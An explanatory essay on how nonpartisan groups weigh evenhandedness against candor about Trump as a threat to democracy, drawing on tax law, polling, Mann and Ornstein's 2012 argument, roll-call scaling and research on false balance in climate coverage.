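# Nonpartisanship and candor when one political actor is seen as the main threat to democracy

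## What evenhandedness and candor each ask

Nonpartisanship means neither supporting nor opposing any party or candidate. Research institutes, charities, courts, universities and many newspapers practise it, partly because the law or their own rules require it and partly so that people of every party will listen to them. Candor means saying publicly what one believes the evidence shows, including who is responsible. A person can usually do both, but this becomes difficult when a nonpartisan observer concludes that one politician or party endangers democracy more than the rest, because many listeners will hear that as joining the other side.

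Suppose a small research charity in Washington has spent a year studying AI-enabled entrenchment, which means an office-holder's use of AI to stay in power despite the elections, courts and other checks that would otherwise remove him. Most of the staff now believe that one sitting leader is more likely than anyone else to attempt it. In their report, they could write "a head of state", which every reader could accept without applying it to anyone in particular. They could write "the US presidency" and list what that office controls today. Or they could name the leader and give the evidence, but then much of his party will stop reading, including legislators whose votes any safeguard needs. The staff may also be wrong. They live in one city and perhaps mostly vote the same way, and a large part of the country may see the leader's opponents as the danger.

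### Three meanings of "nonpartisan"

A board member who tells the staff to "keep it nonpartisan" might mean that they should endorse nobody, which they can do while still criticising one party on every page. She might mean evenhandedness, which is judging every actor by the same standard, whatever the verdicts. Or she might want equal blame, with a paragraph on one party's misconduct for each paragraph on the other's. This form of balance differs from evenhandedness because it requires equal verdicts before anyone has looked at the conduct.

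Applying the same standard to both parties can easily produce unequal verdicts. One such standard is that a losing presidential candidate should accept the certified result. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the 2024 election. Donald Trump refused to accept his defeat in 2020 and pressed state officials and his own vice president to change the outcome. Only Trump fails this test, so a writer who wanted to blame both parties equally would have to search for a Democratic failing of the same size or understate the Republican one. The verdicts are closer if the standard is that a party should not redraw congressional districts mid-decade to gain seats. Republicans in Texas did so in 2025, and Democrats in California responded with their own map, which the state's voters approved that November.

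The choice of test matters as much as its consistent use. A group that has already picked its culprit can choose tests he fails and then apply them consistently. The usual remedy is a conduct standard, a test of behaviour that the group states in advance and applies to everyone. This helps only partly, because people writing a test in 2026 already know who would have failed it over the last ten years of American politics.

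### False balance and false alarm

The staff can create false balance by presenting unequal evidence or conduct as equal. They can also raise a false alarm by calling an actor a special danger when he poses no danger or is no worse than his rivals.

A false alarm harms different people than a failure to warn. When a group uses balance to hide a real difference, it harms citizens who might have acted on a warning, while keeping its own access and reputation for moderation. That harm comes later, when few will trace it to a cautious report. A false alarm immediately harms the accused and the millions of voters it casts as accomplices. It also drives away some of the speaker's audience and makes the next warning, which may be sound, easier to dismiss. An organisation that needs friends in both parties therefore has a selfish reason to prefer balance. One whose donors and staff all dislike the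 same politician has a selfish reason to raise the alarm, because its own circle will reward it for doing so and the people who stop listening never funded it.

Let *p* be the probability that the leader would try to entrench himself, *B* the harm that naming him would prevent if so, and *A* the harm that naming him would do if not. Naming him has the lower expected harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*). If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false one, the staff should speak at any probability above 10 per cent.

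People who agree on *p* can still disagree about whether to name the leader, because *B* counts only the harm that naming him would avert. If his supporters are the ones who could restrain him, and they stop listening when they hear his name, *B* may be close to zero however real the danger is. A rule that gets more permissive as the imagined catastrophe grows also seems suspect. If *B* is large enough, the leaders of both parties meet the threshold, and the staff would have to name them all and say how much more likely they think one is than another to cause the catastrophe.

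AI affects this calculation through *B*. Rulers have so far needed soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to carry them out, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and sometimes enough of them do, which has given democracies a way to restrain rulers even after warnings have failed. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workforces could replace the people whose support a seizure of power now requires. If machines also did most of the productive work, a general strike would put little pressure on rulers.

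A warning that comes after that replacement would reach people who can no longer do much about it, and the damage might outlast the ruler, since a government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a dead leader's values. These are reasons to speak early, on weaker evidence than one would normally want. But they assume AI far more capable, and far more deeply embedded in armies and ministries, than a sceptic has to accept, and 80,000 Hours concedes that power may well stay distributed, for instance if competitors keep pace with the leading developer or existing institutions adapt in time. The same stakes also raise *A*, because if everyone comes to believe that everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first, so a false alarm could help cause a real power grab.

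### What US tax law permits

The staff's lawyer will have a narrower worry about tax-exempt status. Charities, churches, universities and most think tanks are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, a status that also lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the statute bars them from intervening in "any political campaign on behalf of (or in opposition to) any candidate", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). People often call this ban the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, who added it as a senator in 1954.

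The ban concerns candidates, so a charity may still criticise policy and official conduct. It may argue that a president's order is unlawful, that an agency has abused its powers or that a bill would weaken the courts, subject to a separate limit on lobbying. It may name the official responsible, and the rule does not require it to find equal fault with the other party. Cases are harder when the official is also running for office. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then looks at circumstances such as whether the charity refers to voting, how close the election is, and whether an event other than the election explains the timing. A study of a senator's vote is ordinarily lawful if it appears the week after the vote, but may well not be if it is mailed to her constituents in late October with a reminder of polling day. Trump is a somewhat easier case because the Constitution bars anyone from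 being elected president more than twice.

The law bars the group from endorsing anyone but lets it decide how evenhanded and balanced to be. Even that ban is a condition of receiving a subsidy. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a related limit on lobbying, reasoning that Congress had merely declined to pay for such speech, and a federal appeals court later relied on that decision to uphold the campaign ban. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a free-speech challenge to the campaign ban.

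The IRS has long done little to enforce the ban. The Congressional Research Service, citing Congress's auditors, reports that the IRS investigated 205 organisations for alleged campaign activity in fiscal years 2010 to 2017. The current dispute is about churches. Two Texas churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS, and in 2025 the agency, by then under the Trump administration, joined them in asking a court to bar enforcement against the two churches. The judge dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 because federal law gave him no power to grant such relief in a tax matter, and he did not rule on the free-speech question. The plaintiffs appealed, and in September the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Pathway's *Regardless of legal indecision, few pastors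 want to endorse candidates in services* (2026) reports that the court had yet to rule by mid-October. The Treasury and the IRS plan new guidance for houses of worship. None of this would allow a secular research group to endorse a candidate.

In late 2026, an outspoken charity has more reason to fear IRS investigations into the financing of political violence. After the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Trump directed the IRS, in national security memorandum NSPM-7, to make sure no tax-exempt body was financing political violence, directly or indirectly. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 17 November 2026 that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations in the resulting crackdown on left-wing groups. The agency's criminal unit also referred at least four exempt groups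 for civil audits, according to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), a summary of the same report. Officials discussed a fast track for revoking a group's exemption when prosecutors had indicted its leaders, but IRS lawyers raised doubts about it and the agency has not put it in place.

The administration says all this is about conduct. In Townhall's *Scott Bessent Is Coming for Soros, CAIR, the SPLC* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was examining where people entrusted with charities had "enabled violence", and that it would follow the evidence. One of the groups reportedly under review, the Southern Poverty Law Center, faces a federal indictment that alleges secret payments of more than $3 million to people tied to extremist organisations. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock answered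 that NSPM-7 treats opinions as warning signs of terrorism, and cited the law that forbids senior officials to request an IRS investigation of a particular taxpayer. Their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*, asks for enforcement against any group that breaks the rules "regardless of their politics".

Both sides claim to want one standard. It is hard for outsiders to judge which side is meeting it, because the pages that the Times saw do not identify the subjects of the criminal investigations. That uncertainty itself harms the research charity. Stephen Miller, the main author of NSPM-7 and now Trump's choice as White House chief of staff, has said that calling Trump or his immigration policies "authoritarian" or "fascist" incites violence, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups*. Even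 a lawful sentence in a report can therefore seem risky to the people who have to sign it.

### Why the main threat is in dispute

Americans largely agree that their democracy is in danger. Marist Poll surveyed 1,462 adults in late January 2026 for *The State of the Union, February 2026* (2026), and 78 per cent said there was a serious threat to democracy, including 91 per cent of Democrats, 80 per cent of independents and 61 per cent of Republicans. The question did not cover where the threat came from.

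*Authoritarian Attitudes and Democratic Norms in America* (Sonder, 2026) reports a survey by the Pell Center, a research centre at Salve Regina University. In May 2026, the centre asked 2,034 registered voters to choose up to three of the biggest threats to US democracy from a list.

| Chosen among the biggest threats | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 67% | 41% | 4% |
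| Money in politics | 44% | 54% | 27% |
| Voter suppression | 34% | 19% | 6% |
| Disinformation and fake news | 28% | 43% | 56% |
| Politically motivated violence | 13% | 23% | 48% |
| Election fraud | 11% | 17% | 48% |

Another option on the list was "Democratic officials", and 41 per cent of Republicans chose it. Each party's voters thus see the other side as a leading danger, but Democrats focus on Trump, while Republicans worry about a class of office-holders and several kinds of wrongdoing. Among independents, 41 per cent chose Trump and 12 per cent chose Democratic officials, but independents made up only about an eighth of the sample. The same survey, the Pell Center's *Nationwide Survey* (2026), also shows that 68 per cent of Democrats call Republicans "dangerous" and 72 per cent of Republicans say the same of Democrats, though this measures hostility more than any judgement about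 institutions. Among all adults, opinion on Trump is less evenly divided than the party figures might suggest. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 52 per cent called him a threat to democracy and 38 per cent said he was not.

Democrats who name Trump as the main threat cite his attempt to overturn the 2020 result, which ended in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and his pardons for those who took part. They also cite his use of the IRS and the Justice Department against opponents, and his suggestion of nationalising elections, which few people supported in a February poll by YouGov (2026). Republicans cite the prosecutions of Trump during his campaign to return to office, and the decisions in Colorado and Maine to keep him off the 2024 ballot, which failed when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him. They also cite political violence, especially Kirk's killing, and election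 fraud. In October 2026, YouGov found that two-thirds of Republicans expected enough fraud to decide control of Congress.

These complaints are not equally well founded. Courts and recounts found no fraud in 2020 on a scale that could have changed the outcome, so the fraud complaint is better evidence of distrust than of misconduct. The complaint about the prosecutions is harder to dismiss. Grand juries approved the charges and a New York jury convicted Trump, but anyone who judges foreign governments by their conduct would closely examine one whose justice department indicted its chief rival, and should examine the US government just as closely.

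In the January Marist Poll, 43 per cent of Republicans said that checks and balances were not working well, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. In a May survey, 4 per cent of Republicans put Trump among the biggest threats to democracy. The questions differ, and someone who leaves him out of a top three may still have doubts about him. But the staff with the unfinished report can still expect that many Republicans would be ready to read a report on failing checks, and that most of them would stop agreeing with it when it named Trump.

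## Mann and Ornstein blame one party, 2012

Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein faced a similar choice in 2012, but theirs was whether to name a party. They had studied Congress for more than forty years, Mann at the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, and Ornstein at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Reporters quoted them constantly and trusted them to criticise either party. On 27 April the Washington Post published their op-ed *Let's Just Say It*, which argued that "the core of the problem lies with the Republican Party". Their book *It's Even Worse Than It Looks* came out a few days later.

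Both men were Democrats, as the blogger Jeff Weintraub noted when he reprinted the op-ed in *Let's face it, the Republicans are the problem* (2013). Their party isn't evidence for or against their argument, but it gave Republican readers a reason to be suspicious.

### The case against the Republicans

Mann and Ornstein called the Republican Party an "insurgent outlier". They wrote that it was ideologically extreme, scorned compromise, disregarded facts and science, and denied that its opponents were legitimate. Only the complaint about extremism concerns policy, and Mann objected to the party's tactics rather than to radical policies in themselves. He told Lieberman in an interview for *Does journalistic ‘balance’ hurt America?* (2012) that a party was entitled to propose a radical change of course, as long as the public understood what it was proposing.

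Much of their evidence came from Barack Obama's first term. Nearly every Republican in Congress, including 238 of the 242 in the House, had signed a pledge never to raise taxes, which ruled out tax increases as part of any budget deal. In January 2010, after Obama endorsed a resolution to create a commission on the national debt, seven Republican senators who had sponsored it voted against it. Senate Republicans blocked every nominee to run a new consumer finance agency because they disliked the law that had created it. In 2011, House Republicans refused to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing unless Obama accepted their demands, and the country's credit rating fell for the first time. Mann later told HuffPost that this episode had changed his mind.

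For comparison, Mann and Ornstein noted that Democrats had worked with George W. Bush on his education law, supplied votes for his tax cuts and helped pass his bank rescue in 2008. They acknowledged that Democrats also used aggressive tactics, but thought the party usually stayed within the normal bounds of politics.

Mann and Ornstein also saw causes beyond Republican behaviour. In a later essay, *Finding the Common Good in an Era of Dysfunctional Governance*, they argued that both parties had come to act like parties in a parliament, where the opposition routinely votes against the government. A British opposition can do this harmlessly because the majority still governs. In the United States, the president may face a hostile House, and 41 senators can block most bills by filibuster, so the same behaviour can bring government to a halt. A reader who accepts this might put more of the blame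 on the constitution and less on the party that took advantage of it.

The evidence makes a good case that Republicans obstructed Obama more than Democrats had obstructed Bush, but a weaker case that they threatened democracy. A senator who filibusters is using a check on power, whereas in democratic backsliding office-holders weaken such checks. Only the op-ed's complaint about denying opponents' legitimacy comes close to the danger that worried the research charity in the previous section.

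### The charge against journalists and scholars

In the op-ed, Mann and Ornstein also accused the press of false balance, writing that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality." Mann gave the example of the federal deficit in his interview with Lieberman. Reporters typically wrote that Republicans would not raise taxes and Democrats would not cut spending. In his view, this misled readers, because Democrats were willing to negotiate over both and Republicans had ruled out taxes in advance. Ornstein later made a similar complaint about fact-checkers. He thought they would never publish twenty findings against one side and three against the other, whatever the candidates had said.

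Mann and Ornstein advised reporters to stop treating 60 votes as the normal requirement in the Senate, and to point out every time the minority used a filibuster to kill a bill that most senators supported. This advice is useful because it sets a standard of conduct that a newspaper could apply without deciding which party was worse, and would have to apply to Democrats once they were in the minority.

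Mann criticized his own profession in May 2014, in his *Keynote Address on Congress and Polarization* at American University. He told political scientists that many of them would not take the asymmetry seriously because some people would call the argument partisan. He said they do the public a disservice when they "avoid research directions that might produce 'unbalanced' results."

This is hard to check, since nobody can count the studies that scholars chose not to do, but two things count against it. Mann's best evidence came from three of the field's leading scholars, Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who had openly called polarization "a Republican-led phenomenon". Morris Fiorina also wrote in *America's Polarized Politics*, a 2013 review essay in *Perspectives on Politics*, that an attack on Republicans was "relatively uncontroversial" in a discipline that leans Democratic.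 Mann and Fiorina could both be right if political scientists blamed Republicans among themselves but wrote more cautiously for the public.

### How roll-call votes measure the parties

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal relied on DW-NOMINATE, a statistical method that Poole and Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It places every member of Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative. *About the project*, a page on the Voteview website, which publishes the scores, compares the result to a road map on which legislators with similar voting records are close together. A second dimension captures disputes that have divided the parties internally, such as slavery and civil rights.

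The only data are recorded votes. Suppose the Senate votes on raising the minimum wage. The model gives the vote two points on the scale, *y* for the result if the bill passes and *n* for the result if it fails, and assumes that a senator at point *x* will probably choose the nearer one. Leaving out the second dimension, the probability that she votes yes is

*P*(yes) = Φ(*β*[exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2) − exp(−(*x* − *n*)²/2)])

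where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *β* sets how far distance outweighs chance. If she is equally far from both points, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Nobody knows *x*, *y* or *n* at the start. A computer searches for the set of positions, for all members and all votes together, that makes the actual voting record most likely.

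The method compares different periods by using members with long careers as links. A senator who retired in 1990 never voted alongside one who arrived in 2015, but other senators served with each of them. The model allows a member's position to change over a career, but only steadily and in one direction.

Most scores fall between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative). The Pew Research Center, in *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022), compared party averages in the House over fifty years. The Democratic average went from about −0.31 in 1971–72 to −0.38 in 2021–22, while the Republican average went from 0.25 to almost 0.51, a shift nearly four times as large. Part of the Democratic change came from the disappearance of conservative southern Democrats, whose seats mostly went to Republicans, so the party's average could move left even if no member's views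 changed. According to Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric*, five senators the anti-tax Tea Party movement backed in 2010 averaged 0.795, far to the right of their party.

These figures are good evidence of asymmetric polarization in voting, but they have limits that matter for assigning blame. The scores don't take into account what a bill would do. If both parties came to accept same-sex marriage and stopped voting on it, the scores would not show that either had moved left. A conservative can argue that Republicans seem more extreme partly because the policies they resist have moved left, and the scores alone cannot refute this. The scores also depend on which votes party leaders allow, and members often vote with their party on matters that have little to do with ideology.

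The scores can also misplace individuals. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of the House, scored as a fairly moderate Democrat in her first term because she sometimes voted against her party from the left. The model uses only the votes, not the reasons for them, so these counted as votes with Republicans.

Above all, ideological distance is not the same as hostility to democracy. Someone may want to abolish the income tax and still leave office quietly after losing an election. In 2021, House Republicans removed Liz Cheney from their leadership because she kept saying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. They replaced her with Elise Stefanik, who had voted to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes, even though Cheney's voting record was much more conservative than Stefanik's. Expert surveys that score each party's commitment to democratic rules come closer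 to measuring hostility to democracy, though they depend on the experts' judgement.

### Different parties and different tactics

Mann had been making the argument about asymmetry for some time. In *Republicans Slide Right*, a 2010 Brookings op-ed, he and his colleague William Galston pointed out that more than 70 per cent of Republican voters called themselves conservative, while only 40 per cent of Democrats called themselves liberal. They thought this made it much easier for Republicans in Congress to stay united.

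The political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argued in *Asymmetric Politics* (2016) that the Republican Party is the political arm of a conservative movement, while the Democratic Party is a coalition of groups, such as unions, racial minorities and environmentalists, that each want particular things from government. When asked in surveys what they like about a party, Republicans tend to mention principles such as limited government, while Democrats more often mention the groups it helps. A coalition can accept a deal that gives each group part of what it wants. People who think government is too big see even half of a new programme as a loss, so they may reward politicians who refuse to bargain. If this is right, Republicans would compromise less even when acting in good faith.

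In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), the law professors Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen compared the parties' tactics and argued that Republicans had played "constitutional hardball" more often and more aggressively since the 1990s. The term, from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, refers to moves that are lawful, or at least arguably so, but break unwritten rules that both parties had been following. Fishkin and Pozen's examples included government shutdowns, threats over the debt limit and the Senate's refusal in 2016 to consider Obama's Supreme Court nominee, Merrick Garland. They gave several reasons, including that a party wanting less government loses less when government stops working. They also argued that many conservatives believe the country abandoned its constitution long ago, so breaking a recent custom feels to them like restoring an older one. They accepted that Democrats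 play hardball too, as Senate Democrats did in 2013 when they abolished the filibuster for most nominations.

David Bernstein, a libertarian law professor, replied to Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much* (2018) that they had undercounted examples from the Obama administration. Obama kept bombing Libya in 2011 past the 60 days the law allows without Congress's approval, on the theory that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities". He also shielded large groups of immigrants from deportation after Congress declined to pass a law doing so.

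Counting cannot easily settle this, because there is no agreed way to weigh a blocked judge against an unauthorised war. Each side also uses the powers it has. Under Obama, Republicans in Congress could block things and a Democratic president could act alone, so a study of Congress would find mostly Republican hardball and a study of the executive mostly Democratic. It is fairer to compare parties in the same position. In autumn 2025, Senate Democrats, then in the minority, refused to supply the votes needed to fund the government unless Republicans extended health insurance subsidies. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days. Mann had listed shutdowns among the signs of Republican radicalism, so by his standard this one counts against the Democrats. It makes the contrast between the parties smaller than it looked in 2012, but it does not cancel the earlier record, since a default on the national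 debt would do far more damage than a shutdown.

### What the critics thought was missing

Fiorina, who disclosed that he had voted Libertarian since 1980, agreed that Republicans deserved most of the blame, but he thought Mann and Ornstein had let the Democrats off too easily. Democrats in Congress had been a divided party in the early 1980s and were far more liberal by 2010. He cited Galston, Mann's co-author on the 2010 op-ed, who by 2012 was writing that people exaggerated the asymmetry between the parties.

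Fiorina also doubted that only Republicans treated their opponents as illegitimate. Democrats had been calling Republicans fascists since at least 1964, when California's governor said that Barry Goldwater's nomination had the "stench of fascism". In Fiorina's view, Democrats also habitually answered criticism of their policies by accusing the critics of racism. These examples weaken the claim that Republicans had invented something new, but they are weaker evidence that the parties were equally bad in 2012, because Mann and Ornstein objected to how Republican leaders used their votes as well as to what they called people.

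Fiorina's most specific objection was about the order of events. Mann and Ornstein had illustrated Republican conduct in Obama's first two years with a remark by Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, that his main aim was to make Obama a one-term president. McConnell said this in October 2010, about 21 months after Obama took office, so the remark cannot show which party stopped co-operating first. Fiorina thought Democrats had wasted the chance of co-operation in the first weeks, when Obama's chief of staff dismissed Republican amendments to the economic stimulus bill, saying Democrats had the votes. He also found it implausible that Republicans, who had just lost two elections badly, had already settled on total opposition. Mann and Galston, however, wrote that Republican leaders had told their own senators that the strategy was to block every major domestic initiative.

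Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, accused Mann and Ornstein of a double standard. Their 2006 book, *The Broken Branch*, had urged Congress to return to "regular order", the rules that give every member a fair chance to debate and amend bills. He recalled in the Wilson Center's *In Blaming Republicans, Authors Miss the Point* that when Democrats took over and mostly failed to restore those rules, Mann and Ornstein excused them on the grounds that Republican opposition left them little choice. By 2012 the two had almost dropped the subject. Wolfensberger also objected to calling Congress dysfunctional whenever it failed to pass a president's programme, because that definition will nearly always make the party that wants fewer laws look at fault.

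This criticism is more serious than the complaint that they blamed one side. A writer can blame one party and still be evenhanded, but not if they stop applying a rule when their preferred party breaks it. One of Mann and Ornstein's remedies has the same problem. In their 2012 book, they proposed moving more decisions from Congress to the executive branch, which sounded reasonable to people who were watching Republicans in Congress block a Democratic president. Anyone who now thinks the presidency is the greatest danger would regret having taken that advice.

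Mann and Ornstein also came close to opposing a party, which a nonpartisan cannot do. In their op-ed, they hoped that voters would punish extremism at the polls. In his 2014 speech, Mann suggested that a few more decisive defeats in presidential elections might bring Republicans back to the mainstream. He said he wanted a strong conservative party and did not consider himself partisan. His reasoning is consistent, but a Republican who heard a scholar recommend that his party keep losing would reasonably conclude that the scholar had taken a side.

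Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, accepted much of the diagnosis but worried about its effect on people who already agreed with it, an objection that applies even if every claim about Republicans is true. In Big Think's *The Trouble with Mann & Ornstein’s “The Republicans Are the Problem” Frame*, he wrote that liberals and moderates who directed all their anger at a radical opponent would overlook their own contribution to the conflict. Liberals had spent the previous decade building their own donor networks and partisan media. He also thought they were best able to repair political life, and that blaming the other side gave them little reason to try.

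### What naming the party cost them

Ornstein said that readers had recommended the op-ed on Facebook more than 200,000 times within weeks. *Getting serious about fixing Washington*, a hostile commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the Washington Post ran a second long piece by the pair three weeks after the first, and that one of the newspaper's editors praised their book. Mann told HuffPost that many invitations to speak had come in and that the book was selling very well. The office of Steny Hoyer, then the second-ranking Democrat in the House, circulated the op-ed under the heading *Couldn't Have Said It Better Ourselves*.

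The best-known claim about the consequences for Mann and Ornstein is that the Sunday political talk shows stopped inviting them. The claim began about two weeks after publication, when Ornstein told a Washington Post blogger that none of these programmes had shown any interest, as Common Dreams reported. Mother Jones' *The Disappearing Man, a Follow-Up* reported that the book's publicists had tried to get the pair on the shows and failed. In December 2012, HuffPost reported that neither man had appeared on any of the main Sunday shows since the book came out.

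The Nation's *Banned From TV on Conventional Wisdom's Holy Day* lists some exceptions. The two had appeared on a Sunday programme on MSNBC, a liberal cable channel, in June, and on CNN's Sunday programme about the media, *Reliable Sources*, about nine months after the op-ed. They had also been on weekday television, radio and Jon Stewart's comedy show. American University kept lists of Sunday guests that year, and neither man is on its lists for the NBC, CBS and ABC programmes on the first Sunday of June, September or November. These three Sundays are consistent with the reported nine-month absence but cannot prove it.

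The pair's absence from the leading shows is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that their thesis caused it is not. Most of the story comes from the two men and from sympathetic left-wing outlets, and no producer is on record saying that the thesis kept them off the air. Ornstein had appeared on such shows before, but none of these accounts includes a count, so it is hard to tell how much changed. It was also an election year, and campaign strategists and elected politicians filled many of the seats. Overexposure may also have played some part. Barry Sussman recalled in Nieman Watchdog that some newspaper editors had once asked reporters to stop citing the pair because they were quoted so often.

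Mann described another consequence that matters more for a nonpartisan expert. He told HuffPost that the big newspapers could no longer use him as a source in a news story, because editors thought he had "made the case for the Democrats" and would want a Republican to balance him. He and Ornstein refused to appear on television on those terms. Reporters had told him that he was right and that their newsrooms were discussing the op-ed, but he thought the discussions led nowhere. He had no regrets. He told Lieberman that he and Ornstein had built up "capital" over four decades of straight analysis and had decided to spend some of it.

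Whether Mann and Ornstein used their reputation well depends on whom they hoped to persuade. Many people who already distrusted Republicans heard the warning from two respected scholars. But the host of *Reliable Sources* asked whether they simply disliked the direction the party had taken, and the Washington Examiner's *Ornstein and Mann’s False Claims about ‘False Balance’* told conservative readers to be sceptical of "obviously ideological content". Republican politicians and voters were the people who could have changed the party from within, and none of these accounts shows that the op-ed persuaded them.

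### Congress since then

In 2025, 85.3 per cent of recorded votes in Congress set a majority of one party against a majority of the other, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). That is the highest share since the count began in 1953, and more than ten points above the previous record, set in 2023. On these votes, the average Republican voted with the party 95 per cent of the time in the House and 96 per cent in the Senate. The figures for Democrats were 93 and 92 per cent.

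Democrats thus vote together almost as reliably as Republicans do. Mann and Galston's 2010 claim that Democrats are more ideologically diverse could still be true, because a party can bargain internally and then vote as one. The figures do not show which party moved further or behaved worse, since a party can unite to defend a rule or to break one. Nominations also inflate the total, because the Senate often votes twice on the same person, once to end debate and once to confirm.

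In a December 2017 article, Mann and Ornstein still blamed Republicans and said the trouble had started before Trump. Daily Kos' *ICYMI Mann and Ornstein on how Republicans Broke Congress* (2017) summarised the article for its left-wing readers. Mann and Ornstein also wrote a book about Trump that year, *One Nation After Trump*, with the Washington Post columnist E. J. Dionne.

The strongest evidence for Mann and Ornstein's complaint about legitimacy came in January 2021, when 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject certified electoral votes from at least one state. McConnell, whom the two men had treated as a leading obstructionist, voted to accept all the electoral votes.

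## The American press and Donald Trump

Journalists who agreed with Mann and Ornstein about false balance could point to climate coverage, where many newsrooms already admitted the mistake. For years, American newspapers had treated the cause of global warming as an open question, quoting a scientist on one side and a sceptic on the other. In November 2016, two weeks after Trump's first election, Christiane Amanpour of CNN compared this to political coverage. She told a gathering of journalists that the press could not go on giving climate deniers the same prominence as the evidence, and that in politics too she believed in being "truthful, not neutral".

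### How newspapers covered global warming

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) provides the best-known evidence for the climate precedent. It sampled 636 news stories, roughly every sixth one that mentioned global warming in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, from 1988 to 2002. It then sorted the 340 that dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet.

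| How the story treated human causes | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Gave only the case that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the doubts | 6.2% |

They judged the stories against the finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Stories that mentioned the doubters but stressed the human contribution came closest to that finding. More than half of the stories made the scientists look evenly divided.

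Most stories in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced coverage became the norm in 1990, once politicians had taken up the issue and a small group of sceptics had become regular sources. Quoting both sides also suited reporters who lacked the time or training to work out who was right. Opponents of regulation took advantage of this. An industry plan leaked in 1998 called for recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them in public relations. Its success would be measured partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

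By the time Amanpour spoke, this picture of the newspapers was out of date. For *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) read a sample of articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90 per cent reported the science accurately and fewer than 6 per cent treated the two sides as equal. The accurate share was 93.7 per cent in the Washington Post and 91.2 per cent in the New York Times. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 2004 article's, because McAllister and colleagues counted letters and editorials and the 2004 article did not. But they thought it was time to drop the blanket claim that false balance still dominated climate coverage. Other researchers were still citing the 2004 article for that claim.

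Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate reporting, thinks editors overcorrected. His *Climate Journalism is Broken* argues that the campaign against false balance drove certain voices out of the established media and let advocacy pass as reporting. Even if he is wrong about the coverage, an editor who stops quoting people who deny a fact may also stop quoting people who accept the fact but disagree about what to do.

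### Experiments on false balance

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether balanced stories mislead readers. Each of his 393 American participants saw one economic statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain, which should have made them hard to mislead. On the statement that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed, while on one about the minimum wage and jobs the split was 38 to 36. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

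Those who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less on the lopsided questions, even though the same screen showed the exact percentages. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists really were divided.

The effect was small. The comments made people worse at telling questions on which opinion was lopsided from those on which it was divided, which explained about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers after setting aside the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.028). In three similar experiments with film reviews, people who saw one rave and one pan were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when Koehler had participants rate each quotation, which suggests that opposing quotations do more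 harm when people pay attention to them.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of how far experts agreed, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Reminding readers of the consensus led them to give the deniers less weight, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). Exact percentages did not fully protect Koehler's participants, so a sentence saying that most experts disagree probably repairs only some of the damage.

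None of these experiments involved a politician. Koehler chose films and economic questions partly to avoid strong opinions, and he noted that people who already hold such opinions may find it easier to dismiss an expert they dislike. Most readers of a story about Trump hold strong opinions about him.

### What the climate case can justify

A story about the danger Trump poses usually contains several kinds of claim. Some are facts, such as his loss of the 2020 election, which courts and recounts confirmed. A reporter who writes only that Democrats say he lost and Trump says he won misleads readers in the same way the old climate stories did.

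The claim that Trump will try to stay in office when his term ends is a forecast. Pollsters can ask political scientists how likely this is, but the field has few comparable cases to learn from and leans Democratic. Saying that this risk should matter more to a voter than inflation or illegal immigration is a value judgement, on which no expert has special authority.

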